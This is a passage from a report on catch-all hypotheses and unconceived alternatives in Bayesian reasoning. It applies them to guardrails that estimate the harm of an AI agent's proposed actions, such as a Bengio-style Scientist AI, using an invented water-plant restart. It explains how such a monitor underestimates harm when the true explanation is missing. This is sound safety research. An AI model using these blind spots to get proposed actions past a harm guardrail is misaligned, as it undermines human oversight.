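# Unconceived alternatives and catch-all hypotheses in Bayesian reasoning about harm

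## What a catch-all hypothesis is and where it enters an estimate of harm

In Bayesian reasoning, a catch-all hypothesis is the statement that none of the explanations on a given list is true. Statisticians and philosophers of science use it to allow for explanations that nobody has written down. It matters for estimates of harm because the standard Bayesian way to estimate the chance that an action goes wrong is to average over the listed explanations of the situation. If the true explanation is missing from the list, the estimate can be very low and badly wrong, and a reader can't detect the error from the estimate alone.

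### Prior, likelihood, posterior

A Bayesian reasoner expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence:

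P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The denominator P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food safety inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. She gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. All five dishes she orders test positive. The likelihood of that result is 0.01⁵ (one in ten billion) if the kitchen takes the precautions and 0.2⁵ (0.00032) if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability that the kitchen doesn't take the precautions is about 0.9999997.

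To predict an event without knowing which hypothesis is true, Bayesians use the *posterior predictive estimate*, which averages the event's probability under each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's posterior. For the inspector, the chance that a sixth dish tests positive is almost exactly 20%, since the careless kitchen hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability. The same averaging works for harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if two explanations fit the data equally well and an action is dangerous under only one of them, picking one is arbitrary and overconfident, and using the average is safer.

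But the inspector then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated. If they are, every dish will test positive whatever is in it. The sixth dish then has a 100% chance of testing positive, five times her estimate, and her near-certainty about the kitchen has little support.

### None of the above

An *explicit hypothesis* is an explanation that someone has written down precisely enough to say how probable each observation would be if it were true. The inspector had two. Wenmackers and Romeijn define the catch-all as the claim that all the explicit hypotheses are false. In their picture, the explicit hypotheses cover part of the set of all possible assignments of probabilities to the evidence, and the catch-all is only what remains. Adding a new explicit hypothesis shrinks the catch-all by exactly the part that the new hypothesis covers.

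It is an old idea that some possibility always remains beyond the hypotheses considered. Wenmackers and Romeijn cite the physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed in 1906 that two rival hypotheses in physics can both be false, unlike two contradictory theorems of geometry. Light, for example, might be neither particles nor waves.

The catch-all covers two kinds of explanation that seem quite different. The first is familiar but missing from the list, like the contaminated test strips the inspector left out. The second is what philosophers of science call an *unconceived alternative*, a serious explanation that fits the present evidence but that nobody has yet formulated. Neither kind has a term in the average, so the calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

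### Why a zero stays at zero

A calculation that leaves out the catch-all gives it a probability of zero. This is because the version of Bayes' theorem that people use in practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states it, requires the probabilities of the listed hypotheses to add up to one.

Evidence cannot correct a prior of zero. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by P(E), so a zero prior gives a zero posterior however large the likelihood. If the strips are contaminated, five positives are certain, so the likelihood of this hypothesis is about 3,000 times that of the careless kitchen. If the inspector had given contaminated strips a prior of one in a thousand, the five dishes would have raised their probability to about 86%. With a prior of zero, even five hundred positive dishes would leave it at zero, and they would count in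 favour of the careless kitchen instead.

John D. Cook's *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell* (2008) gives a more everyday example. A musician claims to recognize composers and identifies the composer of ten pieces out of ten. A drunk claims to predict coin flips and calls ten out of ten correctly. Most people believe the musician more at first, but the results should strengthen their belief in both claims. Someone who began by thinking it completely impossible for drunks to predict coin flips will still think so after any number of correct calls.

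The statistician Dennis Lindley named this remedy *Cromwell's rule*. Under the rule, only statements that are logically false or true get a prior of exactly zero or one. The name comes from a letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the synod of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken" (quoted in Statistics How To's *cromwells rule*). Giving a catch-all hypothesis a prior above zero is one way to follow the rule.

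Philosophers discuss a close relative of the rule called Regularity, and not all of them accept it. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony showed in 1955 that anyone who breaks it is open to a set of bets on which they may lose and cannot win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a case against it, in which someone spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin. The probability they give to any interval of biases is the interval's length, so they give probability zero to "the coin is exactly fair", which is an interval of length zero. The coin could still be exactly fair, and the person doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

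That objection does little to justify giving the catch-all a probability of zero. Someone who gives zero probability to a single point in a continuum of biases still gives a positive probability to any range of them, however narrow. The catch-all is more like a range than a point, because it includes everything outside a short list.

A more serious defence of leaving out the catch-all is that the probabilities were always conditional. This view goes back to Shimony, who in 1970 proposed a catch-all with no numerical prior. On this view, people rarely have an opinion on whether their list of hypotheses is complete, and their probabilities assume that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The inspector's 20% is then correct as a conditional probability. The philosopher John Earman objected that decisions need unconditional probabilities. Leonard Savage and John Harsanyi could reply that people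 often base decisions on a simplifying assumption because the problem is unmanageable without one. Both have a point, but anyone who compares the number with a fixed limit and acts on the result is in effect giving the catch-all a probability of zero. Whether that simplification does any damage depends on how probable the catch-all is and how bad things are if it is true.

### Guardrails that average over explanations

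*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using rules of this kind to control AI systems. Its design, called Scientist AI, pursues no goals of its own, assigns probabilities to theories about the world, and answers questions by averaging over those theories. Its prior favours short theories, so ten extra bits of description divide a theory's prior probability by 1,024. One intended use is as a *harm estimator*, which outputs the probability that a proposed action leads to a specified harm. Another AI proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and a rule called a *guardrail* blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold and otherwise allows it.

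Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million in philanthropic funding. The work was still under way in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls the simplest version of the rule the posterior predictive guardrail. This guardrail rejects an action when the averaged harm exceeds the threshold. The latest statement of the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the prior gives some correct model of the world a probability above zero.

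An explanation absent from the prior has probability zero, and no amount of computing with that prior will add it. An explanation in the prior can still be left out of the estimate if the system searches only part of a vast space of theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this search problem to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. A better search can in principle find a missed explanation of this kind.

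In the short term, the same proposal would adapt existing language models as guardrails, so it matters how well they do the averaging. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them. The averaging follows the law of total probability, under which an event's probability is the sum, over all explanations, of each explanation's probability times the event's probability given that explanation. In separate calls, Potash asked each model for the probability of the event, of each explanation, and of the event given each explanation, then compared the direct answer for the event with the sum calculated from the other answers. The gap averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most consistent models. Others did markedly worse, and within every model larger gaps tended to go with larger errors against the truth.

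The best current models come close to doing the sum correctly, at least in the range that Potash tested, where the true probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. A guardrail against rare disasters deals with much smaller probabilities. Every test item was also designed to have a complete list of explanations. For example, a news source was either careful or careless, and a machine had one of three faults. If a list lacked the true explanation, a model could still pass this test perfectly, because its direct answer and its sum would agree and both be wrong.

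### A water plant

The following example and its numbers are invented. An AI agent that helps run a water plant asks permission to restart the plant's control software, which has become slow. The harm to avoid is badly treated water reaching customers. A harm estimator has three explicit hypotheses about why the software is slow.

| Explicit hypothesis (invented) | Current probability | Probability of harm from a restart | Product |
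| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A memory leak, which a restart clears | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| A network fault that delays the sensor readings | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.00045 |
| A bad update that has corrupted the stored pump settings | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Average harm | | | 0.00104 |

The current probabilities are posteriors, so they already reflect the logs and readings. The guardrail blocks any action with an estimated harm of 0.005 or more. The average is 0.00104, a little over a fifth of that, so the restart goes ahead.

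Corrupted settings have a probability of only 1%, yet they account for nearly half of the 0.00104 estimate, because a restart is 500 times as dangerous with corrupted settings as with a memory leak. If nobody had thought of them and their 1% had gone to the memory leak, the estimate would have been about 0.00054 and the restart would have looked even safer. An improbable explanation can account for much of the risk, but the three probabilities in the table add up to one, which leaves nothing for a fourth explanation.

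### Three numbers that no model supplies

To make room for a fourth, give the catch-all a probability r, the *reserve*, and scale the explicit hypotheses down by (1 − r) so that everything still adds up to one. Wenmackers and Romeijn do the same with their priors. The explicit hypotheses keep their proportions: the memory leak is still ten times as probable as the network fault. Write h for the probability of harm if the catch-all is true. The law of total probability then gives

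P(harm) = (1 − r) × (average harm over explicit hypotheses) + r × h

This is the ordinary posterior predictive estimate with one more term. The reserve r changes the estimate by r × (h − average harm), where the average is over the listed explanations. It raises the estimate if the unlisted explanations are on the whole more dangerous than the listed ones and lowers it if they are less dangerous, so adding a reserve does not automatically make a guardrail stricter.

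The harm estimator can work out the average from its explicit hypotheses because each has a probability and a prediction, but "none of the above" has neither. We can't get r from the model, because the usual ways of setting a prior compare definite theories (by length, say, or by fit with what else we know), and the catch-all isn't one.

The likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all is just as obscure. It doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects r, because the reserve should change as evidence comes in, like any other probability. To update the odds of the catch-all against the explicit list, we multiply the prior odds by the likelihood under the catch-all divided by the average likelihood under the list, with each listed hypothesis weighted by its prior share. An engineer can say how probable these particular logs would be if the software had a memory leak, but there is no obvious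 way to say how probable they would be if the cause were something not on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave both this likelihood and the prior of the catch-all as symbols without values.

If the cause is corrupted settings, an engineer can trace what a restart would do to the pumps and estimate the probability of harm at about 0.05. The engineer can't do this for a cause that nobody has described, so the probability of harm in that case, h, could in principle lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

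This report later examines a reserve of 0.02 for the invented water plant, twice the probability of the corrupted settings. Whether the restart would still pass depends on what one is willing to assume about h.

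## Whether to expect explanations nobody has thought of

A reserve makes sense only if the list of explicit hypotheses might be incomplete. People often leave familiar explanations off a list, as the food inspector did with contaminated test strips. It is less obvious that there are serious explanations nobody has formulated. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gives the main argument that they exist in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). His evidence is the history of science, and his critics dispute how much that history can support.

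### Stanford's argument

Stanford challenges *eliminative inference*, in which people list the possible explanations, rule out all but one, and conclude that the last one is true. In *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, Magnus (2009) gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. Evidence that clears four of them shows that the fifth is the killer, provided the killer is one of the five. Bayesian updating on a fixed list is a gradual version of the same inference. The inspector became nearly certain of the careless kitchen because the only other explanation on the list fit the evidence so poorly.

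The argument has four steps:

1. Eliminative inference is reliable only if the list includes all the serious alternatives.
2. The historical record shows that past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their favoured theories, including ones that later scientists accepted.
3. So present scientists are probably failing in the same way.
4. So we shouldn't believe our best theories insofar as they rest on eliminative inference.

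For Stanford, a serious alternative is a rival that the evidence of the day supports about as well as the accepted theory. Far-fetched possibilities, such as a demon who deceives our senses, don't count. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, illustrates the pattern with mechanics. Physicists moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to today's. At each stage, the evidence for the accepted theory also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived. New evidence eventually favored the successor over the old theory, but by then the successor had unknown rivals of its own. Stanford calls this "recurrent, transient underdetermination" because later evidence can decide between the theories that fit at any one time, but the situation keeps coming back.

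Philosophers raised this worry before Stanford did. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill wrote that besides two hypotheses that fit the facts, there are probably a thousand more that our minds are "unfitted to conceive". Léon Foucault showed experimentally that light travels faster in air than in water, which fit the wave theory and contradicted the particle theory. Duhem answered that even if this refuted the particle theory, it proved the wave theory only if light could not be something other than particles or waves. Larry Sklar, in his 1981 paper *Do Unborn Hypotheses Have Rights?*, took for granted that vast numbers of respectable hypotheses remain unthought of. Bas van Fraassen warned in 1989 that the best available explanation may be the best of a "bad lot".

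Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, notes that Stanford criticized Sklar for assuming without argument that there are hypotheses nobody has thought of, and that Stanford agreed with his opponents that the mere possibility of such hypotheses is no reason for doubt. Stanford's argument therefore depends on the historical cases.

### Heredity before genetics

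Stanford examines three nineteenth-century theorists of heredity in detail: Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. He chose biology because he expected unconceived alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics.

Darwin's theory of heredity was *pangenesis*, which Novick and Scholl describe in *Presume It Not*. It held that every cell of the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive cells. The offspring receives these gemmules, and they direct its growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents and how a parent could pass on traits acquired during life. It also explained how an amputated limb could grow back (gemmules gather at the wound) and why an ancestor's traits sometimes reappear after several generations (some gemmules lie dormant).

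In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, the parent's body causes the features of the child's body through gemmules. In modern genetics, parent and child resemble each other because both developed from shared hereditary material. Darwin never saw that such a common cause could explain the facts equally well, even when Galton presented a theory of this kind. He called pangenesis provisional in public, but in 1868 he wrote privately to the botanist Joseph Hooker that he felt sure the theory would come back under another name if it was now "stillborn".

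Galton didn't consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others, or that hereditary material might encode an organ without itself growing into that organ. Weismann didn't think of a way for specialized cells to each keep a full, identical copy of an organism's hereditary information.

Novick and Scholl accept all this about Darwin but point out that his colleagues were not convinced. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that pangenesis grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt, but objected that every element was inferred and none was proven. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed its unknowns: the existence of gemmules, two kinds of affinity between them, and their power to multiply. In 1911 Arend Hagedoorn made much the same complaint about Weismann's particles. On Novick and Scholl's account, biologists wanted evidence that a cause exists and can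 produce such effects, and they didn't count a neat explanation as that evidence. Geneticists later supplied the evidence by tracing hereditary differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

This weakens the case against biology as a whole, but Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that explanatory success alone is poor support. The same distinction applies to a harm estimator. In the invented water plant, the memory leak has a probability of 0.90. If that probability rests only on the leak fitting the logs better than a network fault or a bad update, the leak has the same kind of support that pangenesis had. The leak is much better supported if an engineer has measured the software's memory use climbing by the hour and knows that a leak of that size slows such software down. An unlisted cause is still possible, but it would have to be acting alongside a leak big enough to explain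 the trouble.

### From three biologists to science

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that Stanford's cases show the limits of individuals. Three men working within about 25 years missed some alternatives, and other scientists soon found them. A much larger community with more time might do better. Stanford replied that the space of serious alternatives seems to have no definite boundary, so we can't trust any finite search to exhaust it.

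Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford has no evidence for this reply. People often fail to notice alternatives, but we can infer little from that about how many there are. The historical cases don't help either, because Stanford picked theories that scientists later replaced. When several theories of the same phenomenon succeed one another, at most one can be right by today's standards, so his sample was bound to consist almost entirely of failures. And if each field has only a few serious alternatives, every replacement leaves fewer of them, so a long record of discarded theories would be a reason to trust the current one.

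Of the replies to Stanford, Ruhmkorff's matters most for setting a reserve, because the reserve depends on how often lists like this one turn out to be incomplete. To estimate that rate, we need to count the complete lists too, and Stanford's cases include only incomplete ones. Ruhmkorff's objection leaves the rate unknown, but it doesn't support a rate of zero. He doesn't claim that serious alternatives are absent, or even improbable. He says that scientific realists (who hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, including what they say about things we can't observe) still need to give a reason to think such alternatives improbable.

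### What the argument adds to older doubts

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, concedes that scientists don't conceive of all the promising alternatives, and says this is unsurprising. He thinks it matters more which parts of a theory survive when it is replaced. J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed in negative charge. Scientists kept Augustin Fresnel's equations for the intensity of reflected and refracted light after they abandoned the ether he believed in.

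Stanford replied to defences of this sort that realists who give up enough of a theory to be safe have little left worth defending, and that they can identify the surviving parts only with hindsight. Chakravartty offers a test that can be applied in advance, which is whether we know a property well enough to manipulate it systematically. If we do, we should believe in it. Pangenesis would have failed that test, since nobody could manipulate gemmules.

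His reply is mainly about what to believe in science, but part of it also applies to estimating harm. A harm estimator depends on one part of its theory, the predicted chance of harm. Leaving out explanations doesn't change that figure if they are on average as harmful as the listed ones. An operator who had restarted the same software in hundreds of varied conditions would have evidence for the harm figure that doesn't depend on the diagnosis. This affects what we assume about h but doesn't change r.

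Chakravartty also calls Stanford's argument a red herring. Realists already faced the *pessimistic induction*, which says that most successful past theories turned out false, so ours probably will too. He says an answer to that would also answer Stanford. Magnus disagrees, because Stanford's argument generalizes over people rather than theories. A realist can resist the older argument by saying that today's theories are better tested, but to resist Stanford's, the realist would have to say that today's scientists are better at thinking of all the alternatives, which is harder to defend. Stanford's argument also explains the pattern of past failures, since theories fail partly because nobody has thought of the better one. Magnus suggests that scientists miss better theories because people can consider only a handful of possibilities at once, and because research moves forward through a shared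 framework that scientists don't question all at the same time.

Magnus also limits the argument, using an example from 1785. Every object observed by then moved slowly enough that Einstein's special relativity would have fitted the evidence as well as Newton's mechanics did. Magnus argues that physicists were still entitled to ignore relativity, because by the standards of the time it would have looked like a sceptic's fantasy. Stanford would count any theory that scientists later accept as having been serious all along. Magnus replies that if we woke up from a computer simulation tomorrow, we would accept that we had been living in one, but that doesn't make the idea serious today.

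Magnus seems to me to have the better argument about what it was rational to believe in 1785. That would matter less to someone estimating harm, because the catch-all was true in 1785, and they would lose just as much from a true explanation that looked absurd as from one that looked respectable.

Mizrahi, in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford’s New Induction over the History of Science*, tries to refute Stanford's argument by applying it to philosophy. In his version, past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to their favourite theories, so present philosophers probably fail too, and we shouldn't believe their theories. One of those theories is Stanford's own view that we shouldn't believe our best science. Fabio Sterpetti defended Stanford by saying that this parallel argument defeats itself, because it is philosophy too. Mizrahi answers that he doesn't endorse the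 parallel argument and claims only that anyone who accepts Stanford's argument must accept it.

Even if Mizrahi is right, little changes for a harm estimator. It needs only some doubt that its list of explanations is complete, not Stanford's view of science, and doubting Stanford's argument doesn't make the list certain to be complete. Mizrahi's other complaint, that such historical arguments rest on hand-picked cases, does matter for the probability reserved for unlisted explanations, for the reason Ruhmkorff gives.

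### When a failed search counts as evidence

Scientists sometimes argue in the opposite direction, that their theory is probably right because they looked hard for an alternative and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that this can be sound Bayesian reasoning. Let T be the statement that a theory fits all past and future observations, and F the fact that scientists have found no alternative to it. Let Y be the unknown number of alternatives that fit the present data, and D the difficulty of finding them, which includes the searchers' skill and resources. Two theories count as different only if they make different predictions and offer different solutions to the problem. Changing a parameter's value doesn't make a new theory.

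The proof uses five assumptions:

- Once we know Y, learning F tells us nothing more about T.
- Y and D are independent.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
- More alternatives never make it more probable that the theory in hand is the right one.
- For at least two possible values of Y, both with probability above zero, the smaller number makes T strictly more probable and, at some level of difficulty that could occur, also makes F strictly more probable.

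It follows that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search confirms the theory. The proof compares every pair of possible values of Y. In each pair, T and F are both at least as probable given the smaller number of alternatives, so they tend to be true together. The result holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. Failure to find an alternative also confirms that the problem is hard, and may do so more strongly than it confirms the theory. As Dawid (2017) puts this rival explanation in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, perhaps the scientists weren't "diligent or clever enough". Someone who already thought this likely, and thought there were probably many alternatives, would learn little about the theory from a failed search.

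In the water plant example, a failed search should lower the reserve more if the searcher is good at finding unlisted causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reserve is 0.02 and an engineer spends an afternoon looking for a fourth cause of the slow software without finding one. If the engineer would find such a cause 80% of the time when one exists, Bayes' theorem cuts the reserve to about 0.004. At 10%, the reserve falls only to about 0.018.

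Dawid's remedy is to check the field's track record. If other theories in the field survived a search for alternatives, and those theories usually went on to predict correctly, then alternatives in that field are probably few, and the searchers' incompetence can't explain the success. He cites physicists' trust in the Higgs mechanism before the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012. He also says that the argument from failed search can't be shown to carry much weight on its own, and that no theory in any science has been conclusively confirmed this way.

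The independence of Y and D is the assumption most likely to fail in a harm estimate. A complicated plant has more possible faults than a simple one and is also harder to search. Finding no fault is then partly a sign that the plant is complicated, so it can be evidence for many alternatives rather than few. In that case, the theorem no longer guarantees that a failed search is reassuring.

### Machines that propose explanations

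Magnus challenged realists to show that present theorists cover the alternatives better than past ones did. AI systems that generate hypotheses are the obvious place to look for such an improvement. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that human intuition leaves most of the space of possible models unexplored, in cosmology and genetics for example, and that AI can generate models and test them against data at scale. The physicist Mario Krenn and a co-author report that their programs have discovered experimental setups that no human physicist could find. So AI can find possibilities that people miss. This doesn't show that it covers the space of possibilities, and a failed search is informative only if the AI covers that space.

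Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, built problems small enough to list every hypothesis that fits the data, such as all the causal graphs consistent with a set of experiments. They then sampled hypotheses from language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured what share of the full list the models produced. As the problems grew, the models often kept producing valid hypotheses, but they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the list. Reasoning models generally did better than others. On real genetic data with more than 100 valid hypotheses, the models again kept producing the same few.

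Drawing more samples from a model is a slow way to find hypotheses it rarely produces. A hypothesis with probability p of appearing in one draw has probability (1 − p)^N of never appearing in N draws, so we need about 1/p draws to have a good chance of seeing it. If the five most common hypotheses make up 99.9% of a model's output, 1,000 draws will on average produce at most six different ones. A hypothesis with probability zero never appears, however long the model runs. Chen and colleagues recovered part of the missing coverage by changing how they sampled. Newer models may well cover more, but this arithmetic holds for any generator that concentrates on a few hypotheses. Such a generator produces the same short list whether there are three alternatives or three hundred, so its failure to find a new one is weak evidence that none exists.

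Open-ended research problems have no complete list of possible explanations to check against. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 models the puzzles from recent preprints and compared the models' hypotheses with those of the human authors. Models without explicit reasoning clustered around similar ideas, while reasoning models ranged more widely. Every model proposed fewer *null hypotheses* (claims that there is no effect or relationship) than the humans did. This may be because scientists seldom publish null results, so models seldom see them in training. Fault diagnosis also needs null hypotheses, since two odd entries in a log may be unrelated.

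Bao and colleagues also built a simulation that assumes studies using AI share a bias. Adding more studies averages away their independent errors but not the shared bias. Similarly, if ten AI searchers all report finding nothing but share a blind spot, their reports are much weaker evidence than ten independent searches would be.

Machines improve on human searchers in one respect, because a developer can run a model on thousands of problems with known answers and measure how often it misses a common cause, whereas nobody can rerun Darwin's search. The measurement partly addresses Dawid's worry about skill, but the measured rate applies to a real plant only if the test problems resemble the plant's faults.

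### From science to a harm estimate

Giving the catch-all a probability of zero would require a stronger claim than any of these critics defends. Ruhmkorff suggests that serious alternatives may be few, not that there are none. Even the no-alternatives theorem requires uncertainty about their number, because anyone already sure that there are none can't learn anything from a failed search. Philip Kitcher told doubters to "give us a rival explanation", and only then would he consider whether it threatened his confidence. A guardrail can't wait for a rival explanation as a scientist can, because it has to allow or block the restart before anyone finds one.

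None of these arguments establishes how much probability to reserve for explanations nobody has thought of. Magnus doubts that more case studies would establish it, because scientists miss alternatives for different reasons in different fields. Even if 90% of the episodes studied had supported Stanford's view, he wouldn't give the next one a 90% chance of supporting it. Estimates have to come from other sources, such as counts of how often new kinds of event appear or the track record of engineering risk models.

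The history suggests keeping a larger reserve in domains remote from human perception, where things are too small, too fast or too far away to inspect. Stanford thinks the danger is greatest there. The software in the invented water plant is not very remote, because engineers can read its memory use, compare its stored settings with a backup, and ask staff at other plants what went wrong there. A new kind of AI agent acting on several connected systems at once allows fewer such checks and has a shorter history of failures to learn from, so a list of explanations that looks equally thorough deserves less trust.

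The reserve also has to cover familiar faults missing from the list. Stanford's argument doesn't address these, but asking a plant engineer may be enough to find them.

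## Giving the catch-all a prior and a likelihood

To update a reserve as evidence comes in, we need both a prior, r, and a likelihood for the catch-all. George Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints a 1962 exchange in which Barnard, a British statistician, told Leonard Savage that probabilities add up to one only if people take every possibility into account. For hypotheses, that means listing all the ones that might explain the data, which Barnard thought nobody can ever do.

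The likelihoods of the explicit hypotheses don't have this problem. The probability of certain log entries given a memory leak is the same however many other faults are possible. The problem arises when we turn likelihoods into posteriors, because the denominator P(E) includes a term for the catch-all.

### Why the likelihood is harder than the prior

The catch-all is a mixture of theories that nobody has stated, and its likelihood is a weighted average of theirs:

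P(E | C) = sum over all i of P(E | Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ | C)

C is the catch-all, Cᵢ is one of the unstated theories, and P(Cᵢ | C) is that theory's share of the catch-all's probability. To calculate the average, we would need to know both the theories and their shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a new, undiscovered disease. It belongs to the doctor's "none of the above", and no doctor can say how probable a rash would be in a patient who has it.

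The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, called the catch-all's likelihood "totally intractable". It is an average of the likelihoods of the theories in the catch-all, weighted by their probabilities, and Salmon thought we would have to guess the future history of science to know it. Some of these theories have a likelihood of one because they would make the present evidence certain, but they may hold almost none of the catch-all's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that anyone can invent hypotheses that entail whatever has been observed, and that most of them are laughably implausible.

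The prior is hard to set too, but past frequencies offer some guidance. Salmon treats priors as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. Similarly, an engineer could count how often past lists of faults turned out to be incomplete and use that rate as the prior for the catch-all. But the engineer would need a new likelihood for every observation, such as a gap in the logs or a jump in pressure.

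Salmon also considered avoiding the problem by asking directly how surprising the evidence is and using the answer as P(E). For example, light shining on a ball leaves a bright spot in the middle of the ball's shadow, which people who know no optics find very improbable. But the wave theory of light entails the spot, so anyone who gives that theory a probability of 0.3 must give the spot at least 0.3. The rest of P(E) depends on how probable the spot would be if the wave theory were false, including if the true theory is one nobody has thought of.

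### Shimony's catch-all without a number

Abner Shimony proposed his catch-all as part of a theory of scientific inference built on what he called the tempering condition. In *Vindication*, he restates the condition as saying that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of being accepted by the end of an investigation. The philosopher Paul Teller objected that "seriously proposed" was vague. Shimony replied that most researchers already use a rough test, counting a proposal as serious if it comes from circumstances that have produced good guesses before.

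An unconceived alternative can't pass that test because nobody has proposed it. The catch-all reserves probability for it until somebody does. The new theory is then "shaven off" from the catch-all, in John Earman's phrase.

Salmon reports that Shimony argued for giving the explicit hypotheses fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one, because science is difficult and frustrating. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that he suggested giving the catch-all no numerical weight. The two accounts are compatible if "fairly high" is a loose judgment that he didn't want to turn into a figure. Such a judgment may be enough for a scientist deciding whether to keep looking for other theories, but a guardrail can't compare it with a threshold.

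Shimony also warned against too much doubt. Writing about hidden biases in experiments, he argued that if the mere suspicion of some unspecified bias could discredit every test, scepticism would "block the road to inquiry". An operator who refused every restart because something unlisted might be wrong would have the same problem.

### Salmon's ratios

Salmon's own solution was to avoid the catch-all altogether. He took from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, the observation that scientists don't judge a theory in isolation. They choose between rivals, and they never completely abandon an old theory until a new one is available. To choose between two theories, we only need the ratio of their posteriors. Bayes' theorem has the same denominator, P(E), for both, so it cancels when we divide one posterior by the other:

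P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)]

The catch-all's prior and likelihood appeared only in P(E), so they drop out with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends the same formula when some alternatives are unknown.

*The Appraisal of Theories* (Salmon 1990) applies it to astronomy in Galileo's time. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases. The likelihood of that observation is one if the planets circle the Sun, as Copernicus held, and zero on Ptolemy's system, so it settles the choice between those two whatever else might be true. But astronomers had also looked for a yearly shift in the positions of the stars, which a moving Earth should produce, without finding one. Copernicans could explain this only by supposing that the stars were unimaginably far away, which seemed implausible then.

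In Tycho Brahe's system, the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. This system gives both observations a likelihood of one, and Salmon considers it clearly the best theory available before Newton's. Someone who had compared only Copernicus with Ptolemy would have got an overwhelming ratio in favour of Copernicus. They could not have told from that ratio that their catch-all contained Tycho's system.

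### What a ranking can't tell a guardrail

Salmon acknowledged that his formulas only compare theories and don't evaluate any of them singly. His history of optics illustrates this limitation. In the nineteenth century, David Brewster found that some gases absorb light of one precise colour but let through light of a slightly different colour. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory could explain this. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point". Comparing the two theories couldn't have shown this, because evidence that is equally improbable under both doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

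The food inspector has the same problem. After five positive dishes, the careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one. That ratio is correct whether the probability of another cause, such as contaminated strips, is 0 or 0.99.

Ratios are often enough for deciding which fault an engineer should check first. They also give an upper bound on the probability of each listed explanation, since adding a catch-all can only lower it. In the invented water plant, the memory leak's probability can't exceed 0.90. But ratios don't give a lower bound. If the catch-all's probability and the probability of harm given the catch-all could each be anything from 0 to 1, then the overall probability of harm could be too. The guardrail has to compare that overall probability with 0.005, so it needs an absolute number.

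### An urn that punishes a small omission

Unknown theories can matter even when the known ones have nearly all the probability, so we can't always get an absolute number by ignoring the rest. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show this with an urn example in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. They find the opposite assumption, often unstated, in Bayesian work on the history of science.

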